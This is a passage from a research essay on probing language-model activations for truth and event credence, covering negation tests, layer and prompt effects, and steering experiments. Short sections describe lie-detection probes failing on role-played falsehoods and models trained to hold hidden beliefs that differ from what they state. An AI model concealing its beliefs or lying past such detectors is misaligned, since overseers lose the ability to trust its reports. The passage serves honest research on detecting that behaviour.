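| Which country a city is in | 0.85 | −0.63 |
| What a Spanish word means | 0.95 | −0.89 |

The correlation between truth and text probability reverses for negated statements because "The city of Paris is not in" still makes "France" a probable next word, although the resulting statement is false. The probe trained on text probability did well on the original Spanish translations but worse than chance on datasets where the correlation was negative. Probes trained on truth did better, and in the two larger models, those trained on statements comparing the sizes of two numbers classified over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. The models therefore represent something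 related to truth besides the probability of the text. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that it could be a property closely related to truth, such as being commonly believed.

An equivalent test for events would use descriptions in which familiar wording goes with unlikely events as often as with likely ones. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* that their grammaticality probe detected ungrammatical sentences better than sentence probability did, but implausible sentences worse, and that the two measures correlated only weakly. A probe for event credence should similarly be better than sentence probability at predicting event likelihood and worse at predicting which wording is more common. The modal difference vectors have passed part of this test, because they did well on sentence pairs where word association makes sentence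 probability misleading.

### Layers, prompts and roles

Whether a probe passes the negation test can depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they almost always ranked false statements above true ones, because their scores didn't account for the "not". By the middle layers, the probes also worked on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed even in late layers, but they used an older model, nonlinear probes and more varied statements, so it's unclear which difference explains the failure.

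The truth direction also changed with the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the direction for simple facts was almost at right angles to the one found without the question. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions. Probes trained on easier statements also did poorly on harder ones. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of 0.57 on the same kind of claim about five cities, whereas a probe trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82.

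These results count against uniformity for truth, and uniformity may also fail for event credence. A direction found with the prompt "What is the probability that…" might not work on a plain description of the event. Researchers would need to run the battery at several layers and with more than one prompt before concluding that a probe fails.

Unfamiliar wording can also make a probe fail. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) rewrote true and false statements with typos, unusual word order or negations, or translated them, and trained new probes on each version. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was at least 0.96 on the simplest original statements, but it fell as the model assigned the wording lower probability. A probe could therefore do worse on negated questions partly because their wording is less familiar. One could estimate the size of this effect by rewording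 questions without changing their meaning.

A model can also write in someone else's voice. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing people with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight lie-detection probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods in these responses. If a prompt tells a model to play an alarmist who expects an eruption, a probe might similarly recover the alarmist's credence. The researcher should test whether it does.

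Researchers can know what a model believes independently of what it writes by training the belief into it. Cooney (2026) built 13 models with hidden beliefs that differed from their statements in *Did you lie?*, and verified the beliefs in the models' written reasoning. When models were prompted to lie, detectors based on activations or output probabilities had worked better on more capable models, but all of them did much worse on these 13. Event probes now lack a standard to be tested against, and researchers could create one by training models to hold a known credence while stating a different one.

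### Changing the activations

Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster can predict prices well by reversing the uncle's advice, but these predictions aren't the uncle's beliefs, and he doesn't use them to buy stocks. Similarly, a probe can turn a model's activations into accurate probabilities that don't affect what the model does. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) prove that, in a simple class of networks, two groups of inputs can be linearly separable at one layer without affecting the output differently, because a later layer can erase the difference.

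Interventions test for use. Marks and Tegmark showed LLaMA-2 models statements about Spanish words, followed by "This statement is:", and compared the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE". They then added a probe's direction to the activations for false statements. If D is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the size of the effect is

[D(false, steered) − D(false)] / [D(true) − D(false)]

A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model treats false statements as it normally treats true ones. If D is −0.6 for false statements, 0.6 for true ones and 0.42 for false ones after steering, the effect is 1.02/1.2 = 0.85. They also subtracted the direction from true statements and measured the opposite effect. The results for LLaMA-2-13B include these:

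| Training data and method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations, difference between averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Cities and their negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| "Likely" texts, difference between averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The first two directions came from the same data, and probes of both kinds classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but intervening with one had a much larger effect. Good predictions therefore don't identify the direction the model uses. Interventions can mislead too, since the third row's direction, which was for probable text, also made the model call false statements true. Marks and Tegmark suggest this happened because truth and text probability correlate so strongly for these statements. They didn't repeat the intervention on the negated translations, where this correlation doesn't hold.

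An intervention on event credence should likewise include negations. Suppose a prompt describes a volcano, and the researcher steers the activations at the description, which comes before any question. The model then states either the probability that the volcano erupts or the probability that it stays quiet. The table extends the earlier steering example, with events at 30% and 70%, to two volcanoes and shows how the stated probabilities should change.

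| What steering increases | First volcano: eruption (0.3) | First volcano: quiet (0.7) | Second volcano: eruption (0.7) | Second volcano: quiet (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event credence | Up | Down | Up | Down |
| Answer confidence | Down | Up | Up | Down |
| Whatever number the model writes | Up | Up | Up | Up |

The test needs both volcanoes to distinguish lower answer confidence from higher event credence. Either change would move the first volcano's probabilities towards 0.5, up for an eruption and down for quiet. Lower answer confidence would move the second volcano's probabilities down for an eruption and up for quiet, whereas higher event credence would do the reverse. As a further check, higher answer confidence should make the model hedge less in all four replies. Higher event credence should make it hedge more about the first volcano, whose chance of erupting gets closer to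 0.5, and less about the second. Steering along random directions of the same length should serve as a control, since disrupting the model might also pull the stated probabilities towards 0.5.

If a direction represents how likely the model thinks an event is, steering along it should also change replies that contain no number. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. Weakening its belief that umbrellas keep people dry might make it recommend the newspaper. Similarly, steering a model towards expecting rain tomorrow should make it recommend an umbrella more often, whereas steering along a direction for writing larger numbers would not.

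Published interventions have each tested only part of this design. Steering confidence changed how often Gemma 3 27B abstained, but the questions had settled answers. Intervening on the coin-toss direction that Li and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed the stated estimate, so that direction would fail the test. In the study of letter sequences, replacing the hidden-state probabilities changed the predictions as expected. Neither the dice study nor the forecasting study changed the activations that its probes read. No published experiment seems to have steered a model and then asked it about both an event and its negation.
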